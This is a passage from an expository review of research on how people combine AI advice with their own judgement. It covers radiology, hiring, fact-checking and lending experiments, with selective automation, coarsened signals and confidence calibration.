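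The best-fitting explanation combined automation neglect with correlation neglect. The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's information and 0.88 on the radiologists' own. With a weight of 0.26, an AI finding that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. Radiologists may have given the AI's information less weight partly to allow roughly for its overlap with what they had already seen. But in a version of the model that assumed they accounted for the overlap correctly, the weight was still only 0.53, and that version fitted the data much worse. The conclusion also held when the researchers first corrected each radiologist's estimates for overconfidence or underconfidence.

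### Why neglected overlap does harm and underweighting alone does not

Someone who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but stops too early. Suppose a flag should raise the radiologist's estimate from 10% to 50%, and she orders a scan at 30% or above. If her estimate rises only to 15%, she orders no scan, as she would have done without the AI. If it rises to 34%, she orders one, as she would have done at 50%. Whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one that is best under the Bayesian benchmark. She loses some of the AI's value, but given the information she had, her decision is never worse in expectation than the one she would have made without the AI.

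Agarwal and colleagues prove this for anyone who gives their own information its full weight and accounts for any overlap. The proof fails if the AI's presence also makes people discount their own information. It also fails under automation bias, because people who give the AI too much weight can overshoot the threshold.

Correlation neglect can also make people overshoot, as the cloudy patch did, or even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied a film puts the chance at 50%. The AI shows 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will rise from 50% to 71%. But suppose the AI usually shows about 60% for films that look this worrying to her. Then 30% is reassuring, and she should go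 below 50%. If she gave the AI less weight, her estimate would rise by less, but it would still move in the wrong direction.

This helps to explain why the AI did harm when its predictions were uncertain. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, whereas the Bayesian benchmark fell. The researchers also sorted the assessments by how someone who ignored the overlap would use the AI's prediction. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the correct verdict, coded as 0 or 1. Without the AI or the history, the average error was about 0.23.

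| Expected response of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, no further than they should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves in the right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of assessments almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest. If underweighting were the only error, every row would show an improvement.

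### How the choice of truth affects the result

"Correct" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists saw each patient's X-ray and history, then estimated the probability of each condition. The researchers averaged these estimates and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%.

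The researchers had little choice but to use a panel of radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, doctors order it mostly for patients who already look ill, so using only tested patients would distort the sample. A panel can judge every patient, but it can't expose mistakes that radiologists generally share.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on whose judgement is treated as correct. When the researchers used the average view of the other participants as the standard instead of the panel, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to the 43rd or the 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. So the claim that the AI beat most radiologists is much less secure than it first appears.

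The lack of a substantial average gain from AI is a more secure finding than the gain from clinical history. Across the alternative standards the researchers tried, the AI's effect ranged from about 3% less error to about 9% more. The gain from clinical history disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. This isn't surprising, since a standard set without the history can't measure the benefit of using it, but it also means that some of the original gain may reflect radiologists agreeing with a panel that had read the same notes.

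### When overlap makes advice worse than none

The radiology experiment tested one AI on one group of people. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of how the result should change with other systems. They split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the added information − behavioural penalty

The added information is what an ideal decision-maker would gain by also seeing the AI's output, as in Guo and colleagues' measure. The behavioural penalty is what a real person loses by not using both sources ideally. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the added information.

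The cloudy patch is an extreme case. A 90% treatment threshold makes sense if one needless treatment does as much harm as nine needed treatments do good. Among 100 patients who each have a true 80% chance of needing treatment, treating everyone would do 80 units of good and 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm, a net loss of 100 compared with waiting. The AI added no information, so the added value is 0. The penalty is the net loss of 100, which makes the benefit −100.

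Information that adds little on its own can also be very useful when combined with other information. Suppose a disease is so rare that neither a doctor's observations nor an AI's analysis of past records is ever enough to justify treatment. Together they may be enough, if they draw on separate evidence. An AI's accuracy alone therefore does not reliably show how useful it is as an adviser.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. They argue that this share stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. For example, a better model for reading X-rays will find more of what the radiologist noticed and more of what she missed. They then assume that people ignore the overlap completely, and work out who should decide as the AI improves.

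| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI advice, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI advice, then the AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then the AI alone |

With little overlap, even a weak AI helps, because there is little to count twice. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, so its advice is better withheld until it improves. With high overlap, the advice is never worth giving. Every row ends with the AI alone because, in the model, the AI keeps improving while people keep making the same mistake. If people learned to allow for overlap, advising them would remain worthwhile for longer.

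This is a mathematical result, and Amin and colleagues don't estimate the overlap in any real workplace. But it suggests that changing the AI's sources could help in a way that training alone wouldn't. For someone who has already studied the film, a system that analysed laboratory results might be a better adviser than a more accurate system that analysed the film again.

### When people stop checking

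Effort crowd-out happens when a person looks less closely because they have a good adviser, and so has less information of their own than they would without the AI. Unlike the errors above, where the person has the same information either way, it can happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct hiring decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a thorough check always reveals the right answer but takes effort that she values at 0.1. If her AI is right 85% of the time, she checks, because checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to her and following the AI is worth only 0.85. All her decisions are then correct. If her employer buys an AI that is right 92% of the time, she stops checking, because following the AI is now worth 0.92. She is slightly better off, but 8% of her decisions are wrong.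 In this model, undeserved distrust of the AI improves decisions because it keeps her checking. This conclusion assumes that a check always finds the truth.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates had enough mathematical ability to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had to click to open parts of each application, which let him measure effort by clicks as well as time. They earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 extra for accuracy.

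He randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate it was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI, and got feedback after each. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback.

Recruiters with the good AI followed its advice more often than those with the bad AI, and spent less time on each application. They also scored lower on a ten-point scale that combined the correctness of each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference came mostly from experienced recruiters, who did better than inexperienced ones with the bad AI but worse with the good or perfect AI.

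The experiment became better known through an account that claims more than the results support. In a passage from his book *Co-Intelligence*, republished by Big Think, Ethan Mollick describes recruiters with the better AI as lazier and less accurate than those with the worse one. He adds that they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua's results contradict this last claim, because on average recruiters did better with either AI than with none.

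Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also questions how much the difference between the two AIs mattered. By his reading of the results, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the bad AI and 74.4% with the good one, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Collins concludes that recruiters with the good AI relied on it too little. It would have scored 85% on its own, so overruling it lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

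The recruiters with the good AI did put in less effort, but these figures show that their largest loss came from under-reliance. Making them more suspicious of the AI would therefore do little to improve their decisions. They seem to have overruled it without checking enough to know when they should.

Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions as well as different percentages. The good AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the bad one as performing "well" and making "some". The wording alone could have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

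Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) present a more general theory in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. In their model, a person receives AI advice, decides how much more information to gather and then acts. She reasons correctly throughout and weighs the value of further information against the effort of getting it. Chen and colleagues ask whether the advice makes her decisions better or worse. They don't count the effort she saves, because an employer or a patient usually sees only the decision.

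Chen and colleagues prove that if there are only two possible truths, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, AI advice never makes a person's decisions worse on average. This seems to contradict Dell'Acqua's model, in which candidates are also either good or bad. The results differ because Dell'Acqua assumes that checking takes a recruiter the same effort however sure she already is, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that the effort depends on how much uncertainty the check removes, so checking gets easier as the AI narrows the question. A recruiter who must read a whole file either way is closer to Dell'Acqua's model, while a radiologist who needs only a quick look to confirm a clear finding is closer to Chen and colleagues'.

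With three or more possible truths, advice can do harm even in their model. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and seriously harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can make her sure enough to stop testing, although the tests would have improved her decisions. With four possible truths, advice can also draw her attention to the wrong question. For example, a radiologist might spend her time working out which of two minor conditions the AI has detected, and look less carefully for cancer.

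If the AI is reliable, checking its advice less may be sensible, so a fall in effort is not evidence of a mistake. Checking less becomes a problem when the errors do more harm than the time saved is worth. Teaching people about probability won't help someone who has correctly worked out that checking isn't worth her while. Her employer would have to make checking easier or reward it more.

### Matching symptoms to causes

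Researchers need more than a person's first and final verdicts to tell these causes apart. For each case, it helps to record the person's probability estimate before seeing the AI's advice, the AI's estimate, the person's final estimate, the correct answer, and what the person opened and for how long. It also helps to ask people how often they think they and the AI are right. To study effort, it works better to compare separate groups with and without the AI, because asking the same person for an answer before and after the advice can hide a drop in effort caused by having the AI.

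Misuse may have more than one cause, as in the radiology experiment, so a researcher should test for all of them before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Data that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the AI's answer but stops too early in most cases | Too little weight on the AI | b is below both d and 1 after allowing for overlap, and the person's guess at the AI's accuracy is too low |
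| Abandons well-founded answers when the AI disagrees | Too much weight on the AI | b is above both d and 1, and the person examines cases as carefully as without the AI |
| Keeps own answer even on kinds of cases they often get wrong | Overconfidence | Unaided probabilities are more extreme than the person's record justifies, while their guess at the AI's accuracy is about right |
| Becomes surer when the AI repeats what they have already seen, and does worse when the AI is unsure | Correlation neglect | The person's unaided estimates rise and fall with the AI's among ill patients and, separately, among healthy ones, and a model that ignores this overlap best predicts their final answers |
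| Misses errors they would catch when working alone | Effort crowd-out | People randomly given the AI spend less time or open less of the file, and catch more of its errors when they have to examine the case in full |

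## Deciding which cases go to the AI, to a person, or to both

An organisation can change which cases people decide instead of trying to correct how they use AI advice. It can let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to people, which is called selective automation. It can also choose whether those people see the AI's exact probability, a rough category or nothing. These choices allow far more designs than anyone could test one by one.

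*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, last revised August 2026) presents a method for comparing all these designs using the results of a single experiment. The method requires only a measurement of how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, not a theory of how they reason.

### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

Suppose the task is to judge whether statements are true or false. The method has four steps.

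1. Calibrate the AI. The designer groups past statements by the AI's raw score and replaces each score with the share of statements in that group that were true. If 57% of them were true, the AI's assessment of the next statement with that score is 0.57.
2. Show people these assessments and record how often they classify the statements correctly. V(x) is the share they get right when they see an assessment of x. They can also use their own knowledge or look things up.
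3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. If it gives a statement a 0.81 chance of being true, it should answer "true" and will be right 81% of the time. If it gives a 0.24 chance, it should answer "false" and will be right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.
4. Automate the statements on which the AI's accuracy is higher than V(x), and send the rest to people.

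These are some of the estimates from their fact-checking experiment:

| AI's assessment | Accuracy of people who see it | Accuracy of the AI alone | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | AI |

People did better than the AI between about 0.33 and 0.69, so the rule automates statements below 0.33 and above 0.69.

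At an assessment of 0.70, the AI is wrong about three statements in ten, and people who saw the same assessment were wrong slightly more often. The upper threshold can therefore sit at a level that few managers would call safe to automate. The right threshold depends on how well people do with the advice, so a designer can't set it by picking a level of confidence that sounds high enough.

A person who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. Automation therefore improves accuracy here only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If passing a false statement does more damage than rejecting a true one, the designer can follow the same steps but measure average harm instead of accuracy.

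### Whether to show the exact assessment

V also determines how much to tell the people who decide. For example, if the AI rates 42 of 100 statements at 0.24 and the other 58 at 0.81, the average rating is 0.57. If the designer shows people 0.57 for every statement, they should get about 64 right. If the designer shows each statement's own rating, they should get about 76 right, made up of 73% of the first group and 79% of the second.

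Separating the groups helps because V is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate of V is roughly U-shaped, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. When V is convex, blurring the assessment can't improve accuracy, so people should see it in full.

In other settings the curve might bulge upwards in places, and the designer would do better to merge assessments there. This could happen if precise advice made people stop checking. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who scored lower with the better AI, would be an example if that difference is real.

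### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults on the research platform Prolific each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, supplied the AI assessments without web access. Participants gave a probability on a slider and could use a search link. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. After each statement, they saw the right answer.

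People classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. But people did much better than the AI on the statements it was unsure about, and much worse on the ones it was sure about.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how well five designs would work, then tested them on 2,000 new people that September. Each person judged eight statements under each design, in random order. The experiment's public registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), dates the plan for this second round to 30 August.

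| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show people no assessment on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

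The best design was more accurate than either the AI alone (73.3%) or people alone (68.9%), so it achieved complementarity. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's assessment of the statements they received added 0.2 percentage points to overall accuracy, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. V is fairly flat in this range, so learning that a statement has a 45% or a 60% chance of being true hardly helps someone.

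The design that hides the AI's assessment automates slightly more, handling every statement the AI rates below about 0.39 or above about 0.68. People learn only that 57% of the statements they will judge are true. A statement that the AI rates at 0.35 is worth sending to a person only if that person sees the rating.

The AI's assessment is much more valuable when people must decide every case, raising accuracy by about three and a half points. A three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability. It showed people the average for the low, middle or high group that the assessment fell into: 24%, 57% or 81%. Some commercial products use similar traffic-light displays, but participants saw numbers, so the result doesn't show that colours or phrases such as "likely true" would work equally well.

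The researchers also calculated that a formula combining each person's stated probability with the AI's would have scored 75.3%, barely more than the best design they tested. Collecting people's opinions for such a formula would therefore have added little to selective automation in this task.

An older approach, algorithmic triage, would have predicted people's behaviour less well. It typically assumes that people are equally accurate on a group of cases whether they know which group it is or see all cases mixed together. Based on participants' accuracy without AI advice, it would have predicted 61% accuracy for the low group of the three-level signal and 74% for the high group. The actual figures were 73% and 78% because people used the information in the signal, a response that V already includes.

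### Less checking, but mostly too much confidence

Seeing the AI's assessments made people check less. They spent about 8% less time on each statement (44.6 seconds instead of 48.3), clicked the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%, and reported using outside sources for 63% instead of 69%. The drop was largest when the AI was confident. In the first round, people spent about 40% less time on statements it rated certain to be true than on those it rated at 0.5.

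Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this effort crowd-out made people's own information only 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated below 0.25.

Selective automation saved far more time. If automated statements count as taking no human time, the average fell to 20 seconds per statement with the assessment shown and 16 without it. An organisation with many statements to check might prefer not to show the assessment, since that saves another four seconds per statement with almost the same accuracy.

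The larger problem was overconfidence. In the first round, statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. They made these errors even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

In Grether's formula, they gave the AI's information a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. When their own information should have multiplied the odds by 4, it multiplied them by about 9. The researchers estimated that removing only this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while removing only the neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

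The radiology experiment found the reverse. Radiologists gave their own information close to its proper weight and the AI's far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Moehring told Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that radiologists learn from long practice how much weight to give their own reading.

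This explanation is plausible but untested. Besides experience, the two groups differed in their task, the AI they used and the information they could look up. The researchers also estimated the biases in different ways. The fact-checking analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it assumes that everyone combines information by the same rule. A designer can't infer from either experiment which bias a new group of users will have.

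Exaggerating the AI's confidence to offset either bias could slightly reduce accuracy once people learn what the displayed numbers mean. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the screen showed 100% whenever the true assessment was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or lower. If people took these numbers at face value, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest assessments. Once people learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would have hidden useful differences between cases.

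### When the predictions fail

The method can predict the results of untested designs because it makes the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on the message's wording or the mixture of cases behind that probability.

A label of "50%" beside a set of statements can mean that the AI is unsure about each one, or that the designer has mixed equal numbers of statements that the AI confidently classifies as true and as false. The method assumes that people will judge both kinds of set equally well.

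This fails if people know much the same things as the AI. They would then be unsure about the first set and get about half of it right, but would recognise which statements in the second set were true and get nearly all of it right. A curve measured on the first set would badly underestimate their accuracy on the second.

In the fact-checking experiment, this overlap was small. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The overlap was probably still enough to explain why people without the AI's assessment scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%, since statements that were easy for the AI seem to have been slightly easier for people too.

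A radiologist and an AI that study the same X-ray overlap much more in the information they use, so a hospital would have less reason to trust the method's predicted accuracy. It could still use the method to choose a promising design, but should test that design directly. The AI must also stay calibrated. If the mix of cases changes and only 65% of the cases rated 0.81 are positive, the system will keep automating them when people might do better.

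### What changes with a better AI

Because V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse their 2024 estimate of it with a newer AI's assessments. Their August 2026 revision does this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web search, on 5,000 of the original statements.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
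| Best mix | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix still sends about one statement in seven to people, but this improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of those statements lie close to the thresholds, where people are only slightly more accurate than the AI. An organisation would have to decide whether that gain was worth paying people to judge them.

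A more important change is in the second row of the table. Having people make every decision was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but it would be more than three points worse with the newer model, because people would overrule the AI on many statements it had judged correctly.

These estimates assume that people would treat an assessment of 0.81 from GPT-5.6 Sol the same way the 2024 participants treated one from GPT-4o. No new experiment has tested this. If people have since become more willing to accept AI assessments, they might do better than the table suggests. Some of the model's apparent errors may also be errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of them and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

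### Showing only a recommendation

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, reached a different conclusion about what to show people. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. An AI trained on past loans estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time.

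| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact probability | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every application would have scored 66%, and following the AI would have scored 82%. The yes-or-no message at 50% also saved about three seconds per application compared with the exact probability.

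Less information helped because it made the specialists' doubts less likely to determine the decision. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. A specialist who has doubts and underweights the AI's estimate might settle on 45% and refuse the loan. If the screen shows only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, it could be 60% or 95%. The average estimate in that group might be 80%, which could raise her own estimate above 50% and lead her to approve the loan.

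Approval is the better decision here because the AI's prediction already reflects her evidence. The AI had access to everything in the application, and the specialists' own judgements added nothing to its prediction, so when they overruled it they were more likely to be wrong than right. The fact-checkers could search the web, and their judgements did add something, especially when the AI's confidence was low.

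A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this account. They found that the signal that would make their participants agree with the AI most often, rather than judge most accurately, was also a yes-or-no signal, with the dividing line at just over 50%. Before choosing a display, a designer should therefore test whether people's unaided judgements improve on the AI's predictions. If they don't, and a person must still decide, a plain recommendation may work best. If they do, the display should leave people room to disagree when the AI is unsure.

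The threshold also has to suit the decision. Messages based on a threshold of 30% or 70% did no better than having no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the point at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change their decision. That point was 50% in their experiment because wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a loan cost participants the same. If a default cost the bank four times as much as a good loan earned, the threshold would be 80%.

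Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no predicted gain from tailoring their designs to people's ability, effort or overconfidence. Specialists don't always choose the format that works best for them. When offered a choice, 69 took the exact probability, 45 took a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. Of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal, only 31% chose one, while half took the exact probability.

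Theoretical work suggests that simpler signals have limits. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that they are least able to offset biased reasoning in decisions where information is most valuable. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, gives a separate reason to simplify advice that applies even if people reason well. If opening a case for review has a fixed cost, the advice mainly helps someone decide whether to open it, and fine differences in the score may not affect that choice.

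### When two judgements are better than one

Earlier studies mostly compared the performance of people with AI assistance to that of people or AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed such comparisons in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It predates the current models, and the fact-checking estimates show how quickly a better AI can change the result for a single task.

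More recent work examines when complementarity is possible. Campagner and colleagues separate delegation, where either the person or the AI decides a case, from integration, where someone combines both judgements. Integration can outperform either one alone only if the person or the AI can recognise and correct the other's errors. High average accuracy on both sides isn't enough, because they may fail on the same cases.

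Two simple rules can combine yes-or-no judgements from a person and an AI. The first reports a disease only if both detect it, and the second reports it if either does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor and an AI each detect 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy ones, and their errors are unrelated. Under the first rule, they would on average detect 81 of the ill patients and wrongly flag 9 healthy ones. Under the second, they would detect 99 and wrongly flag 171.

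| Rule | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or AI alone | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90.0% |
| Both must detect the disease | 81 of 100 | 891 of 900 | 97.2% |
| Either may detect it | 99 of 100 | 729 of 900 | 82.8% |

Requiring the doctor and the AI to agree before flagging a patient as ill improves accuracy because most patients are healthy, but it misses 19 ill patients instead of 10. Flagging a patient when either one does misses only one ill patient but raises 171 false alarms. If 90% of the patients were ill, this second rule would also be more accurate. In practice, the doctor's and the AI's errors are usually related, so the benefits would be smaller. If they always made the same mistakes, both rules would give the same results as using either one alone.

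Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which an AI is so much better than the people using it that they stop correcting it. People and the AI together then can't do better than the AI alone, even if people could have caught some of its errors. They also found that complementarity is still possible despite some automation bias if people and the AI tend to fail on different cases.

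### Reasons to keep a person in charge

An organisation may want a person to decide even when automation would be more accurate. Accountability is one reason. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain that US mortgage lenders remain liable for loans that break the rules even if an automated system recommended approval. Lenders also find decisions from an opaque model harder to explain and defend to a regulator or court. When Wells Fargo faced a discrimination lawsuit over its credit-scoring algorithm, it defended the algorithm as a tool for assigning riskier applications to more experienced staff.

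The person affected may also want to contest the decision. A borrower who is refused a loan needs reasons he can dispute and someone with the authority to change the outcome, and a probability of 43% provides neither, even if it is accurate.

Conditions can also change. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts that a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. Someone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Such cases are uncommon, and people who look for them everywhere will overrule the AI too often. But if an economic shock suddenly makes past repayment records misleading, a loan officer may notice before there is enough new data to recalibrate the model.

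Keeping people in charge of every case led to more errors in these experiments. In fact-checking, it lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%, or 26 more errors per 1,000 statements, and more than doubled the time people spent. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol imply about 37 more errors per 1,000. In lending, specialists with the best signal still scored eight percentage points below the AI, or about 80 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications.

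These losses are easier to justify if the person has the time, information and authority to provide the benefits the organisation wants. A loan officer who accepts every AI recommendation may satisfy a rule that requires a human signature, but she can't give a refused applicant an independent explanation. Where the law permits automation, an organisation could let the AI decide first and give applicants a right of appeal to a person. This would cost less than reviewing every case, but it wouldn't catch mistaken approvals, which few borrowers have reason to report.

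## Showing how sure the AI is

A designer has three ways to tell the person making the final decision how reliable the AI is. An overall accuracy figure describes the whole system ("right on 80% of past films"). A confidence score describes a single answer ("92% sure about this film"). The AI can also express doubt in words ("I'm not sure, but this may be pneumonia"). The overall figure helps a radiologist decide whether to use the system at all, but she needs information about each case to decide which of its findings to accept.

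### One figure for overall accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people respond to a figure for a model's overall accuracy. They asked 1,994 people online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing a model's answer. Some people read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on the earlier data but gave the same answers on these 40 cases.

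In the first half, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than the rest. A feedback screen then showed everyone their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before this screen and about 1% after it. In a second experiment, people who saw the model score only 55% followed it about equally often afterwards, whether they had first read that it was 60% or 90% accurate.

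Learning from experience is sensible, but 20 cases are too few to show much about how accurate an AI is. An AI that is right 80% of the time will score below 70% or above 90% in about one in six runs of 20 cases. A hospital could therefore show the AI's long-run record beside its recent results, with the number of cases behind each.

*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) describes an experiment in which 281 people judged ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was right on seven of them. Telling people that the AI was 75% accurate did not significantly change how often they followed its advice. This is consistent with the speed-dating results, where stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had much the same effect as stating none. People may already assume that an AI is moderately accurate, so only a surprisingly high figure changes what they do.

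A third group in the loan experiment also read an analogy comparing the AI's accuracy with the punctuality of French trains, the efficacy of a vaccine or the reliability of a weather forecast. This group made the right decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither. The experiment found no change in reliance or trust that would explain the drop, but participants' comments show how an analogy can fail. Some people knew nothing about French trains, and one who distrusted week-ahead weather forecasts concluded that the AI was equally unreliable.

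### A confidence for each case

A confidence score beside each finding could help the radiologist choose which ones to accept, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful. If an AI is right on 80% of films and shows "80%" beside every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist learns only its overall accuracy. To be useful, the AI's confidence must also tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity.

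Suppose the radiologist reads every kind of film with 70% accuracy. She has 100 films to read and can work with one of three AIs, all perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence the AI shows | AI alone | Sensitivity | Best score with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every film | 80 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 95% on 60 films, 57.5% on 40 | 80 | 0.78 | 85 |
| 98% on 50 films, 56% on 50 | 77 | 0.80 | 84 |

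With the second AI, she should accept its findings on the 60 films marked 95%, of which it gets 57 right. On the other 40 she should use her own judgement, because she gets 28 right and the AI would get 23. With the third AI, the same approach gives 49 + 35 = 84 correct findings. The third AI is more useful to her than the first, even though it is less accurate.

The sensitivity column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The chest X-ray AI's 0.85 was a similar score, but it compared patients with and without a condition instead of right and wrong answers.

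The radiologist gains only because she is better than the AI on the films it is unsure about. If those films are hard for everyone and she gets only 55% of them right, her best score with the second AI is 80, which she gets by always following it. If she is right on only half of all films, she should always follow whichever AI she has, and the third AI becomes the worst choice. Li and Steyvers find the same limit in their mathematical model, where only the AI's accuracy matters when a person is guessing.

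Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by relabelling the scores, as in the fact-checking experiment. But relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same score, so improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

Li and Steyvers also tested whether people benefit from sensitivity in practice. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 rounds and learned the right answer after each round.

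| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it advised, but it helped them more than three of the more accurate AIs did. Its confidence was almost always higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so people could tell when to ignore it.

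Real systems are less helpful than that. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models' sensitivity on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. The AI in the table's second row is in that range, and the people it advised scored only two points higher than those whose AI gave uninformative confidence. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people, and the study gave them the right answer after every case, which few workplaces do.

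At this level of sensitivity, hiding the AI's doubtful answers instead of labelling them would remove many right answers. In an example from the same paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by discarding more than half of its right answers, or at least 38 of the 75 in every 100. Showing those answers labelled as low-confidence would let someone who knows the subject recover some of them.

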